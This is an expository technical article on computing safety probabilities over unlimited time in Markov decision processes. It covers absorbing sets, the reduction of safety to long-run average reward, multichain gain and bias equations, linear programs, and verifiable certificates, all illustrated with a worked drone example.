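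The key step is to show that if the system stays in a set that includes its boundary with probability 1, then no disturbance can push it out. If one could, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, and the system would leave the set with positive probability.

Wu and colleagues use this result when the noise distribution is unknown. Computing the worst-case set requires only the range of the noise. They then use noise samples to bound the probability that a run starting outside this set reaches it within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe region.

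### Why safety forever needs a safe place to end up

Wu and colleagues' theorem says that if any state has a positive safety probability, however small, then some state is completely safe. The reason is simple for finite models. Suppose the highest value of V over all states were 0.6. Dividing every value by 0.6 would give another solution of the equation, still at most 1 and larger than V. But V is the largest such solution, so this is impossible. The same argument rules out every other value strictly between 0 and 1, so the highest value of V is either 0 or 1. If no state is fully safe, every state therefore has a safety probability of zero. For example, if the drone had to fly out again as soon as it reached its dock, V would be zero everywhere.

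Tkachev and Abate study the same question for continuous states under a fixed policy. Their central notion is the absorbing set, a set that the process never leaves once it has entered. They proved that the states with a safety probability of 1 form the largest absorbing set inside C. If C is bounded and includes its boundary, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, then the following are equivalent:

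- C contains no absorbing set except the empty one.
- The safety probability is zero from every state.
- The equation for the safety probability has only one solution, which is zero.

In that case the probability of surviving also falls at least geometrically. For some number of steps m and some ρ < 1, the probability of surviving m steps is at most ρ from any starting state, and every further m steps multiply this bound by ρ.

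If there is an absorbing set, they show, under a somewhat stronger continuity condition that always holds in finite models, that a run which stays in C forever must at some point enter the largest one. The safety probability therefore equals the probability of reaching that set before leaving C. For the drone, this gives another route to V(site). The drone reaches the dock on the first attempt with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 it passes through the edge and is back at the site for another attempt. The total is

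$$0.9 \times (1 + 0.08 + 0.08^2 + \dots) = 0.9/0.92 = 45/46$$

Fixing the values on the absorbing set at 1 also removes the ambiguity in the equation, because the remaining equations then have exactly one solution. In a finite model, a search through the possible transitions can find the absorbing set in time that grows at most with the square of the number of states in C.

### Noise without bounds

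Consider a system with a single number x as its state, which must stay between −1 and 1:

$$x' = x + u + w$$

Here x′ is the next state, u is the control and w is noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The best the controller can do is to cancel x by choosing u = −x, so that the next state is simply w. The system then leaves the interval only if w is more than four standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability of 0.0063% at each step. The safety probability is the same from every state in the interval:

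| Steps | Highest safety probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| unlimited | 0 |

At ten steps per second, the first exit comes after about 26 minutes on average. No controller can do better, because centring the next state on zero minimizes the risk of exit.

Now suppose that the noise follows the same bell curve but never exceeds 0.75 in either direction. This removes only the 0.27% of values beyond three standard deviations. The next state then always lies between −0.75 and 0.75, so the safety probability over unlimited time is 1. A cut-off at 1 would give the same probability. With a cut-off at 1.01, the system would leave the interval about once in 100,000 steps, so its safety probability over unlimited time would be zero again.

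Likewise, no controller could give the pendulum a positive safety probability over unlimited time if its disturbance had no cut-off. The noise in Gao and colleagues' room example has no cut-off, so although the room stays in its range for 50 minutes with probability 0.98, it stays there forever with probability zero.

Unbounded noise does not always have this effect. Tkachev and Abate analyse one-dimensional systems in which the strength of bell-curve noise may depend on the state. If the strength is constant, every bounded region has a safety probability of zero over unlimited time. The exception is a system with a resting point at which the noise vanishes. An example is

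$$x' = 0.5x + 0.5x\xi$$

where ξ is standard bell-curve noise. At x = 0 nothing moves, and close to 0 the disturbances are small. The average of x² halves at every step, so Doob's inequality bounds the probability of ever leaving the interval from −1 to 1 by the square of the starting value. The safety probability is at least 0.75 from x = 0.5 and at least 0.99 from x = 0.1.

Stronger noise removes the protection. Tkachev and Abate show that the protection depends on the average logarithm of the factor that multiplies x at each step. If that average is zero or more, the safety probability is zero from every state except the resting point.

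### Tiny changes in the transition probabilities

The cut-off example shows that safety over unlimited time can depend heavily on very rare events. Tkachev and Abate give a general construction that starts from any process with a positive safety probability over unlimited time. The modified process behaves as before with probability 1 − δ at each step, and with probability δ it jumps according to a fixed distribution that may land outside C. For small δ the one-step probabilities barely change. But every state now has at least a fixed positive probability of leaving C at each step, so the safety probability over unlimited time is zero everywhere, however small δ is.

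If the drone had a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step at the dock, say from a roof collapse, it would still survive 1,000 steps there with probability 0.999 and a million steps with probability 0.37. But V(dock), the highest probability of staying safe forever, would fall from 1 to 0, and V(site) and V(edge) would also fall to 0.

With a deadline, errors in the one-step probabilities can add up, but the total error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Tkachev and Abate point out that such bounds are therefore no help over unlimited time. This matters for grid models because their one-step probabilities are always slightly wrong.

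If the transition probabilities come only from fitting a curve to data, Tkachev and Abate note, a negligible change to the curve can remove every absorbing set from C. No finite amount of data can distinguish a risk of zero per step from a risk of one in a trillion, yet over unlimited time the first can give a safety probability of 1 and the second a probability of 0. To conclude that V is positive, the designer therefore has to know something about how the system works, such as that a drone on the ground with its motors off cannot fall. Without such knowledge, the designer can still ask for the probability of staying safe over a stated number of steps.

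## Why the long-run average reward equals the probability of staying safe

The recursion for V has many solutions because it doesn't fix the overall scale. Omidi and colleagues (2025) remove this ambiguity by adding a reward. The controller earns 1 for every step in C and 0 for every step outside it, and once the system leaves C, it cannot return. The highest long-run average reward from a state then equals V, so any method that solves average-reward MDPs can also compute safety probabilities.

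### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step from a given starting state:

$$g^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, E_s^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r(s_k, a_k)\Big]$$

No finite stretch of the run affects the long-run average reward, or gain. For example, the drone starts at the site and earns a reward of 1 for every step before a crash. If it always inspects, it earns rewards for about 1,000 steps and then nothing, so its gain is zero. If it instead returns whenever it is at the site and stays at the dock once there, its gain is 45/46. The table gives the expected average reward per step over the first N steps.

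| N | Inspect forever | Return and stay at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 0.952 | 0.979 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.978 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.978 |
| Limit (gain) | 0 | 45/46 |

Over ten steps, inspecting looks better. Only the long-run average ranks the two policies by their safety over unlimited time.

The bias is the total reward that a policy collects early on, above or below what the gain accounts for. Yu and Heidt give the standard formula:

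$$h^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} E_s^{\pi}\big[r(s_k, a_k) - g^{\pi}(s_k)\big]$$

If the process cycles, the partial sums may oscillate forever, in which case the definition uses the limit of their running averages. For the drone that returns and stays, the expected rewards from the site are 1, 1, 0.98, 0.98, 0.9784 and so on. Their excesses over the gain, 45/46, add up to about 0.047, which is the bias of the site. The average over N steps is roughly the gain plus the bias divided by N. For ten steps, that gives 0.978 + 0.005 = 0.983, as in the table.

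### Why one equation is not enough

Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe the gain of a stationary policy as an average of the rewards earned in the recurrent classes, weighted by the probability of ending up in each. Under the policy of returning and staying, a drone at the site ends up in {dock}, where the reward is 1 per step, with probability 45/46, and in {crash}, where the reward is 0, with probability 1/46. The policy's gain is 45/46 from the site, 1 from the dock, 18/23 from the edge and 0 from the crash state.

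If the best gain were the same number ρ from every state, one equation would be enough to find it:

$$\rho + h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') \Big\}$$

This equation has no solution for the drone's model. A crashed drone stays crashed and earns nothing, so the equation at the crash state gives ρ = 0. At the dock, the drone can earn 1 per step by staying, so the equation there requires ρ to be at least 1.

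A multichain model therefore needs a separate gain for each state and two equations, which we can call the gain equation and the bias equation:

$$g(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, g(s')$$

$$g(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A_*(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') \Big\}$$

Here $A_*(s)$ is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation. In a finite model, the two equations always have a solution, and the $g$ in every solution is the optimal gain.

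Wang and Atia explain why the gain takes priority. With t steps left, the most the controller can expect to earn from state s is roughly t g(s) + h(s), where g is the gain and h is the bias. When t is large, even a small difference in gain outweighs any difference in immediate reward and bias.

For example, one inspection at the site lowers the drone's expected gain by 0.001 × 45/46, or just under 0.001. Inspecting is therefore not in $A_*(\text{site})$, and the bias equation does not compare it with returning. If it did, inspecting would have the higher value, 1.047 against 1.026, because inspecting keeps the drone at the site, where the bias is 0.047, and returning usually takes it to the dock, where the bias is zero.

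Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, use a version in which both equations range over all actions. This version gives the same gain, but h may not be the bias. For the drone, the bias plus 23 times the gain works as h, because the penalty for inspecting is then large enough to show up in the bias equation too.

The gain equation is the recursion from the previous section, so with a gain of zero at the crash state, every multiple cV with c between 0 and 1 still satisfies it. The bias equation settles the scale. At the crash state it gives g = 0. At the dock, if c is positive, staying is the only action in $A_*$, and the equation reads

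$$c + h(\text{dock}) = 1 + h(\text{dock})$$

so c must be 1. With c = 0, it would require h(dock) to be at least 1 + h(dock), which is impossible. The only solution for the gain is therefore V itself.

The drone has only one stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, but it still needs both multichain equations because that policy has two recurrent classes. Omidi and colleagues give a different reason for using these equations, which is that the optimal policy may not be unique.

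### The theorem and a short proof

The reduction uses the modified model described earlier, in which every state outside C is absorbing. The reward is 1 in every state in C and 0 elsewhere, regardless of the action. The task is to find the policy with the highest gain.

To see why this works, fix any policy π and any starting state s, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the modified process is in C at step k. Since the process cannot come back after leaving, it is in C at step k only if it has been there all along:

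$$q_k = P_s^{\pi}[s_j \in C \text{ for all } j \le k]$$

As noted earlier, these probabilities never increase with k, and their limit q is the probability that the process never leaves C.

The expected reward at step k is exactly $q_k$, so the gain is the limit of the running averages $(q_0 + \dots + q_{N-1})/N$. These have the same limit as the sequence itself. For any small ε there is a step K after which every $q_k$ lies within ε of q, and the first K terms can shift the average by at most K/N, which shrinks to zero. Therefore

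$$g^{\pi}(s) = P_s^{\pi}[s_k \in C \text{ for all } k]$$

The modified and original processes behave identically up to the first violation, so the right-hand side is also the probability that the original system stays safe.

The equality holds for every policy, including those that use the whole history or choose actions at random. The highest gain $g^*(s)$ therefore equals the highest safety probability V(s). With finitely many states and actions, standard theory, which Ávila and Junca summarise, adds that a single stationary deterministic policy attains the highest gain from every state at once. That gives the theorem of Omidi and colleagues, in which $K_\alpha$ is the α-safe set:

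$$s \in K_\alpha \iff g^*(s) \ge \alpha$$

If the optimal gain at s is at least α, the optimal policy stays safe from s with probability at least α. Conversely, if some policy stays safe from s with probability at least α, its gain is at least α, so the optimal gain is too.

The theorem assumes that some policy attains the highest gain. In the earlier example with infinitely many actions, each less risky than the last, the highest gain would be 1, but no policy attains it and the state is not fully safe.

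The designer does not have to choose α before solving the problem, since comparing the optimal gains with any α gives the α-safe set.

### The published proof

Omidi and colleagues give a longer proof. One direction resembles the argument above. A policy that stays in C with probability at least α earns a total reward of N over N steps with at least that probability, so its gain is at least α.

For the other direction, they split the optimal gain according to where the system is at step k under the optimal policy:

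$$g^*(s) = \sum_{s'} P_s^{\pi^*}[s_k = s']\, g^*(s')$$

States outside C have gain 0 and fully safe states have gain 1. If the probability of being in a state that is in C but not fully safe tends to zero, the optimal gain equals the limiting probability of being in the fully safe set.

A lemma in the paper's appendix is meant to supply that step by proving that these remaining states are transient. The lemma is true, but its proof is circular. It assumes that such a state is recurrent and then derives a contradiction from "the fact that the state is transient", which is the claim to be proved. The proof also treats a recurrent state as if the system's long-run probability of being there were 1. This is false in general, since a system that alternates forever between two states keeps returning to both but spends only half its time in each.

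Suppose that a state s in C is not fully safe but is recurrent under some stationary policy, so the system is certain to return to s infinitely often. Since s is not fully safe, under this policy the system has a positive probability of leaving C from s. Once it leaves C, it can never return to s, so with positive probability it returns only finitely often, which contradicts recurrence.

Even with the repair, the longer route depends on the model being finite. For example, suppose a machine becomes more reliable with age, and its risk of failure is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. Its state is its age, so there are infinitely many states. Each age occurs only once, so every state in C is transient. The fully safe set is empty because the machine can still fail at any age. Yet the machine has a probability of about 0.58 of running forever. The probability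 of being in the fully safe set is always zero, so splitting the gain as the longer route does would give the wrong answer. The short proof still gives 0.58, because it uses only the fact that failure is irreversible.

### If violations were reversible

The states outside C must be absorbing. Suppose instead that a repair crew returned every crashed drone to its dock one step after the crash. A policy that sends the drone from the site back to the dock and keeps it there would have a gain of 1, because the drone would eventually stay at the dock in every run, even though it crashes first in 2.2% of them. The optimal gain would be 1 in all four states, so the theorem's criterion would classify even the crash state as fully safe.

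A policy that leaves the dock whenever it can and always inspects is even less safe. Each cycle averages one step at the dock, 1,000 at the site and one crashed, so the policy's gain is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. It crashes infinitely often with probability 1.

If the system can return to C after leaving it, the long-run average reward is the expected share of time spent in C. This is at least the probability of never leaving C, because runs that never leave C earn the full reward at every step. Using the average reward to estimate the safety probability can therefore overestimate it, sometimes by almost 1.

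The share of time is the right quantity for other problems, such as steady-state policy synthesis, where the designer specifies how often the system should visit certain states in the long run and looks for a policy that achieves this. In *Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, Atia, Beckus and colleagues give the example of an agent stranded on three frozen islands. It starts on the largest and cannot return after crossing to either of the smaller ones. It must spend at least 25% of its time on an island's logs, 5% at its canoe-building site and 10% fishing, and within those limits it should fish as much as possible.

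*Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) mentions aircraft maintenance as an application, where the long-run failure rate of components has to stay below a small threshold. A long-run rate makes sense here because replacing a failed part reverses the failure.

A joint constraint over unlimited time is a special case of a steady-state constraint. If violations are absorbing, requiring the system to spend at least a share α of its time in C, on average over runs, is the same as requiring a safety probability of at least α. For steady-state constraints in general, according to *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (2025), only policies with infinite memory can achieve some combinations of visit frequencies, though policies that use only the current state can come arbitrarily close. For safety alone, a stationary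 deterministic policy attains the optimum exactly.

### Other rewards and horizons

The reward also has to continue for as long as the system is safe. If the drone instead received a reward of −1 when it crashed and 0 at every other step, the total reward in any run would be at least −1. The average over N steps would then be between −1/N and 0, so every policy would have a gain of zero. Policies would differ only in their bias, which would equal minus the probability of ever crashing. Choosing between them would mean maximising a total reward without discounting, which Yu and Heidt point out is generally more demanding than maximising an average. Rewarding every safe step avoids this, because a crash then ends the reward permanently and lowers the long-run average.

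Every state in C must give the same reward. Suppose the drone could choose between two docks. It always reaches the near one, where the reward is 0.5 per step. It reaches the far one, where the reward is 1 per step, with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. The long-run average reward is 0.5 for the near dock and 0.9 for the far one, so maximising it would send the drone on the riskier flight.

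The average reward over a fixed number of steps also cannot replace the probability of staying safe over those steps. If the drone inspects 1,000 times, its expected average reward is 0.632, but its probability of surviving all 1,000 inspections is only 0.368. The average is higher because a run that crashes halfway still earns half the reward. The two numbers become equal only in the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity, so the recursion with a deadline is still the right tool for missions of fixed length.

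The limit doesn't distinguish between policies when no state is fully safe. With the one-in-a-million risk of a roof collapse at the dock, every policy would have a gain of zero from every state, so every policy would be optimal, including one that inspects until it crashes.

Their biases can still differ. The difference $q_k - q$ is the probability that a run is still in C at step k but leaves later. The bias is the sum of this difference over all steps, which equals the expected number of steps in C, counting only the runs that eventually fail. When every run fails, the bias is the expected survival time. Starting from the site, this is about 978,000 steps if the drone returns and stays at the dock, and 1,000 if it inspects forever. Yu and Heidt call a policy bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. Here such a policy keeps the drone flying or docked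 for as long as possible on average. Finding one requires solving another pair of nested equations, with minus the optimal bias as the reward in the second.

### Ávila and Junca's closed-set theorem

Ávila and Junca connected average reward with reachability several years before the 2025 paper, which cites them. They call a set A closed under a policy if the process never leaves A after entering it. They set the reward to 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, and prove that the gain equals the probability of ever reaching A for every policy under which A is closed.

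The proof is similar to the one above. Because the process cannot leave A, the probability of being in A at step t equals the probability of having reached A by step t. As t grows, this probability increases to the probability of ever reaching A, so its running averages have the same limit. The theorem also covers models with countably infinite sets of states and actions.

The earlier result also covers safety. If the unsafe states are made absorbing, no policy can leave that set, so the average reward for being outside C equals the probability of ever leaving C. The system is always either in C or outside it, so the average reward for being in C is one minus that probability. The mathematical core of the 2025 theorem was therefore already available. Omidi and colleagues stated the result explicitly for α-safe sets and applied it to control systems under noise.

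Ávila and Junca also apply their theorem to a related family of sets. The p-domain of attraction of A is the set of states from which some policy keeps the probability of being in A at or above p in the long run. They assume that at least one policy can keep the process in A. Any policy can then be replaced by one that copies it until the process reaches A and keeps the process there afterwards, without lowering the long-run probability of being in A. The p-domain is therefore the set of states whose optimal gain is at least p. In the drone example, the 0.95-domain of the dock is {dock, site}, the same as the drone's 0.95-safe set, because the drone can stay safe forever only at the dock.

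To test the method, they computed these domains for an object moving on a 100-by-100 grid in a north-west wind, with a target region in the middle. The object was not certain to reach the target from any state outside it.

In reach-avoid problems, the system must reach a set A before it reaches a set B. They make both sets closed, so the system can't leave either one, and give a reward only in A. The highest gain is then the highest probability of reaching A first. They simulated the resulting policy on a 100-by-50 grid with obstacles, with 500 runs from each of two starting points. Every run from the first point reached A. Most runs from the second, where the computed probability was low, drifted away. They also treat a version that limits the probability of hitting B, which requires remembering whether the system has already been in B.

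Omidi and colleagues close only the unsafe set, so their construction gives a different gain from the reach-avoid construction when the target is not a safe place to remain. If the drone's target is the site, the reach-avoid construction keeps the drone there once it arrives and gives the site a gain of 1. The safety construction lets the drone continue, with the risks that follow, and gives the site a gain of 45/46.

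In a finite model, we can still write the safety problem as a reach-avoid problem whose target is the fully safe set, because V is the highest probability of reaching that set before leaving C. For the drone, this target is the dock, and both constructions give the site a gain of 45/46.

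## Solving the problem by linear programming

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The optimality equations for gain and bias contain a maximum over actions, which is not linear. But a number is at least the maximum exactly when it is at least the value of every action, so we can replace each maximum with linear inequalities, one per action.

### The primal program

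The program has two variables for each state, g(s) and h(s):

$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \sum_s \mu(s)\, g(s)$$

subject to, for every state s and action a,

$$g(s) \ge \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, g(s')$$

$$g(s) + h(s) \ge r(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s')$$

Here r(s) is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, every state outside C is absorbing, and the weights μ(s) are any positive numbers that add up to 1.

The first inequality, the gain constraint, requires the gain g of each state to be at least the expected gain of the next state, whichever action is taken. The second, the bias constraint, ties g to the rewards and sets its scale, as the bias equation did. For a drone that stays at its dock, h(dock) appears on both sides of the bias constraint and cancels, which leaves g(dock) ≥ 1.

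Any g that satisfies both constraints is at least V in every state. To see this, fix a policy and a starting state s, and add up the bias constraints along the first N steps. The h terms cancel except for the first and the last. By the gain constraint, the expected value of g at later steps never exceeds g(s), so

$$N g(s) + h(s) \ge E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r(s_k)\Big] + E[h(s_N)]$$

Dividing by N and letting N grow removes the h terms and leaves g(s) on the left and the policy's gain on the right. This holds for every policy, so g(s) ≥ V(s). Minimising g then gives V, provided that some h satisfies the constraints together with V.

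The drone has six pairs of state and action, so its program has twelve constraints on eight variables:

| State, action | Gain constraint | Bias constraint |
|---|---|---|
| dock, stay | always true | g(dock) ≥ 1 |
| dock, go | g(dock) ≥ g(site) | g(dock) + h(dock) ≥ 1 + h(site) |
| site, inspect | g(site) ≥ 0.999 g(site) + 0.001 g(crash) | g(site) + h(site) ≥ 1 + 0.999 h(site) + 0.001 h(crash) |
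| site, return | g(site) ≥ 0.9 g(dock) + 0.1 g(edge) | g(site) + h(site) ≥ 1 + 0.9 h(dock) + 0.1 h(edge) |
| edge, recover | g(edge) ≥ 0.8 g(site) + 0.2 g(crash) | g(edge) + h(edge) ≥ 1 + 0.8 h(site) + 0.2 h(crash) |
| crash, none | always true | g(crash) ≥ 0 |

The smallest possible values are g(crash) = 0 and g(dock) = 1. The constraints for returning and recovering then give g(site) = 45/46 and g(edge) = 18/23, the same numbers as before.

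The weights have to be positive because a state with zero weight drops out of the objective, so minimizing the objective need not lower g there. If only the dock had positive weight, the program could return any value of g between 45/46 and 1 for the site.

### Why the plain bias does not fit

We still need to find an h for this g. The obvious candidate, the bias of the optimal policy, violates the bias constraints for inspecting and for leaving the dock. This bias is 0.047 at the site, 0.255 at the edge, and 0 at the dock and after a crash. With these values, the left side of the constraint is 1.026 for inspecting and 1 for leaving the dock, while the right side is 1.047 for both.

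Adding 23g to the bias, as in the previous section, makes both constraints hold. The new h is 23 at the dock, 22.55 at the site, 18.26 at the edge and 0 after a crash. The constraint for inspecting becomes 23.5255 ≥ 23.5247, and the one for leaving the dock becomes 24 ≥ 23.55.

This is allowed because h does not appear in the objective, so the program needs some h that fits and does not care which. Adding M times g to h raises the left side of each bias constraint, relative to the right side, by

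$$M\Big(g(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, g(s')\Big)$$

This is never negative, by the gain constraint. It is zero for actions that preserve the gain, and the plain bias already satisfies the constraints for those actions. It is positive for all other actions. A finite model has finitely many actions, so one large enough M works for all of them. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) cites this as a textbook result.

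The required size of M depends on the smallest loss of gain that a bad action can cause. For the drone, 22.2 is enough. If an inspection caused a crash once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, g would be the same but M would have to be about 22,200. The solver would then have to compare very small differences in g while handling very large numbers in h, which is awkward in floating-point arithmetic.

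The inequalities also have an advantage over the equations they come from, which can have solutions with the wrong gain when both maxima range over all actions. Ávila and Junca state that every solution has the optimal gain in this case, but the drone is a counterexample. Let g = (2, 45/23, 36/23, 0) for dock, site, edge and crash, and h = (0, 1, 19.57, 96.65). Both equations hold in every state, but a gain of 2 is impossible because no reward exceeds 1. At the dock, staying attains the maximum in the gain equation and leaving attains it in the bias equation, so no action attains both. Zurek and Chen cite a similar example by Bertsekas, and they prove that some policy attains both maxima exactly when the solution also satisfies the version with restricted actions. The linear program avoids this problem because it minimises g, which gives 1 instead of 2.

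### The dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The variables of this one describe how often a policy uses each action. For each pair of state and action, z(s, a) is the long-run frequency of the pair and y(s, a) counts its use before the process settles:

$$\max_{z,\,y \ge 0}\ \sum_{s \in C} \sum_a z(s, a)$$

subject to, for every state s',

$$\sum_a z(s', a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s, a)\, z(s, a)$$

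$$\sum_a z(s', a) + \sum_a y(s', a) = \mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s, a)\, y(s, a)$$

The objective is the share of time spent in C. The first constraint requires the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it in the long run. The second constraint covers the period before the process settles into this long-run behavior. It requires the probability that starts in s', which is μ(s'), together with any that enters s' during this period, to either move on or settle there.

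If the drone starts in each of its four states with probability 1/4, the optimal solution has z = 0.690 for staying at the dock and z = 0.310 for the crash state. The transient frequencies, which are the expected numbers of times the drone takes each action, are y = 0.489 for returning and y = 0.299 for recovering. The optimal value is 0.690, and the primal program gives the same value, (1 + 45/46 + 18/23 + 0)/4.

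In each state where some action has positive z, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its z. In all other states, it uses y in the same way. Under this policy, the drone stays at the dock, returns from the site and recovers at the edge.

The dual solution used to obtain the policy has to be optimal, as in Ávila and Junca's version of the rule, although Omidi and colleagues write that any feasible solution works. Suppose the drone stays at the dock but always inspects at the site. Then y = 450 for inspecting, y = 0.25 for recovering, z = 0.25 for staying at the dock and z = 0.75 for the crash state. These numbers satisfy every constraint, but the rule turns them back into the same policy, whose safety probability from the site is zero.

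### A policy without the dual

For safety, the actions can be found without the dual, because in every state any action that maximises the expected next value of g is optimal. This contradicts a further claim by Omidi and colleagues, that finding the actions requires the dual.

This follows from the proof that V is the largest solution of the recursion, which showed that a policy taking V's maximising actions stays safe from s with probability at least V(s). The bound holds however ties are broken, even if the controller switches between tied actions from one step to the next.

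The same argument works with an inequality, which will be useful below. Let f be a function that is at most 1 in C and 0 outside it, and let π be a policy under which

$$f(s) \le \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, f(s') \quad \text{for every } s \in C$$

Then, for every n, f(s) is at most the expected value of f after n steps, so f(s) is at most the safety probability of π from s.

For average rewards in general, Ávila and Junca's theorem requires the chosen action to maximise the right side of the bias equation as well as preserve the gain. A reachability problem shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose the drone is at its dock and must reach the site. It can do so with certainty, so the highest probability of reaching the site from the dock is 1. Staying at the dock and leaving both lead to states where this probability is 1, so both actions preserve the gain, but a drone that always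 stays never reaches the site.

One step of the safety proof fails here. The dock has value 1 but is not in the target, so the expected value after n steps does not show whether the drone has arrived. The bias h breaks the tie between staying at the dock and leaving. With a reward only at the target, h is larger by 1 at the site than at the dock, so leaving attains the maximum in the bias equation and staying falls short of it by 1. Safety needs no such tie-break, because a drone that waits in C already satisfies the specification.

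### Which way errors run

Since every feasible g is at least V, a solver that stops before it reaches the optimum overstates safety. In the extreme case, setting g to 1 in C and 0 outside it, with h = 0, satisfies all constraints of any such program and gives every state in C a safety probability of 1. Schmid and Lygeros proved that, in a program that computes safety over a fixed number of steps, no feasible solution lies below the true probability for any state or step.

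Value iteration, which repeats the recursion in sweeps over all states, also overestimates V, because its values fall towards V from above. After ten sweeps, the value at the drone's site is 0.991 instead of 0.978. More seriously, the maximising action there is to inspect, and a drone that inspects at every visit has a safety probability of zero.

The usual stopping rules do not help. If value iteration stops when no value changes by as much as 0.001, it stops after the third sweep with a value of 0.998 for the site, but the recommendation changes from inspecting to returning only after 22 sweeps. If an inspection carried a risk of one in a million, that change would take about 22,000 sweeps, each changing the value at the site by no more than a millionth.

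The rule for choosing actions is also sensitive to small errors in g. The expected next value is 0.97826 for returning from the site and 0.97728 for inspecting, so treating differences below 0.001 as ties may produce the policy that always crashes. Zurek and Chen give a bound that explains how such a small difference can cause such a large loss. A policy's loss is at most the largest expected number of times it takes an action that lowers the gain, multiplied by the largest such drop, plus the error in the bias equation. A drone that always inspects does so 1,000 times on average, and each inspection lowers the gain by 0.000978. The product is 0.978, and the error term is zero for a suitable h. The bound is exact here, since the drone loses its entire safety probability.

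A solver that works in floating-point arithmetic also accepts slightly violated constraints, so the g it returns may be too high or too low. Omidi and colleagues solved their programs with MOSEK, a commercial solver of this kind. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists such solvers among the sources of error in verification software, along with rounding, bugs and unsound algorithms.

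### Lower bounds that hold

The simplest way to get a reliable number is to evaluate the returned policy exactly. Once the policy is fixed, the model is a Markov chain. Its recurrent states in C have a safety probability of 1, and the states outside C have 0. A system of linear equations determines the rest, and solving it with fractions instead of floating-point numbers avoids rounding error. For the drone that returns from the site, the system has two equations in two unknowns. For the drone that always inspects, the only recurrent class reachable from the site is the crash state, so the result is zero. Even if the optimisation went wrong, the number is a lower bound on V, because an actual policy achieves it.

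**Interval iteration** runs value iteration twice, once from above and once from below, and stops when the two results are close. The lower run can start from 1 on the fully safe set and 0 elsewhere. It cannot start from 0 everywhere, because zero solves the recursion and the run would stay there. As noted earlier, the recursion has only one solution once the values on the fully safe set are 1, so both runs converge to it.

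At the drone's site, the lower run gives 0.9 after one sweep, 0.972 after three and 0.97825 after ten. The upper run gives 0.991 after ten sweeps and 0.9784 after 23. The lower run can safely be stopped early because its values never decrease, so they satisfy the inequality for f above, and the policy that maximises them is at least as safe as they indicate. From the first sweep on, the drone returns from the site under this policy.

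The function f is a **certificate** because anyone can verify it by checking one inequality per state, without trusting the software that produced it. One certificate for the drone is f = (1, 0.978, 0.782, 0). At the site, returning gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.782 = 0.9782, which is at least 0.978. At the edge, recovering gives 0.8 × 0.978 = 0.7824, which is at least 0.782. This proves that the safety probability from the site is at least 0.978.

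A set of numbers below V can fail to be a certificate. If the value at the edge is 0.77 instead of 0.782, returning from the site gives only 0.977 and the check fails, even though 0.77 is a correct lower bound.

Upper bounds take more work, since zero satisfies the reversed inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues add a rank to each state, which is an upper limit on the number of steps within which the system could fail whatever the controller does. A state may have a value below 1 only if its rank is finite. In the drone example, the edge has rank 1 and the site has rank 2. The drone can stay at the dock, so the dock cannot have a finite rank and its value must be 1. A feasible pair g and h of the primal program also certifies an upper bound, if one checks the constraints in exact arithmetic.

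Because of rounding, values that satisfy the inequalities in theory often violate them slightly after floating-point sweeps. Chatterjee and colleagues fixed this by always rounding towards the safe side and by mixing each new value with the old one so that the values kept strictly rising or falling. They built this into Storm, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic models, and wrote a separate checker that they proved correct with a proof assistant. Exact or approximate methods produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems within 15 minutes each. Finding a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but the search usually ran out of time for models with more than ten million. The checks also exposed bugs in their own implementation.

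Farkas certificates, an older type of certificate, come from the linear programs for reachability. According to *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a Farkas certificate certifies one bound for the initial state only, whereas a function like f covers all states. The same paper modifies Farkas certificates to cover all states too.

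### Certificates for average costs

Since the safety probability is a long-run average, certificates for long-run averages look like a natural tool. Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs*, study Markov chains, in which the policy is already fixed. To prove that the average cost is at least ρ, one looks for a function h with

$$\rho + h(s) \le c(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, h(s') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

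where c is the cost per step. On a finite chain this is enough. On an infinite one it can prove something false. Their example is a queue in which a customer arrives with probability α at each step and otherwise the server finishes with one, if anyone is waiting. The cost is 1 whenever the queue is empty. With α = 1/3, the queue is empty half the time, so the average cost is 0.5. Yet for x waiting customers the function

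$$h(x) = 2.4 \cdot 2^x - 2.7x$$

satisfies the inequality with ρ = 0.9. The exponential term does the damage. The expected value of h keeps growing as time passes, and this growth makes up for the missing cost.

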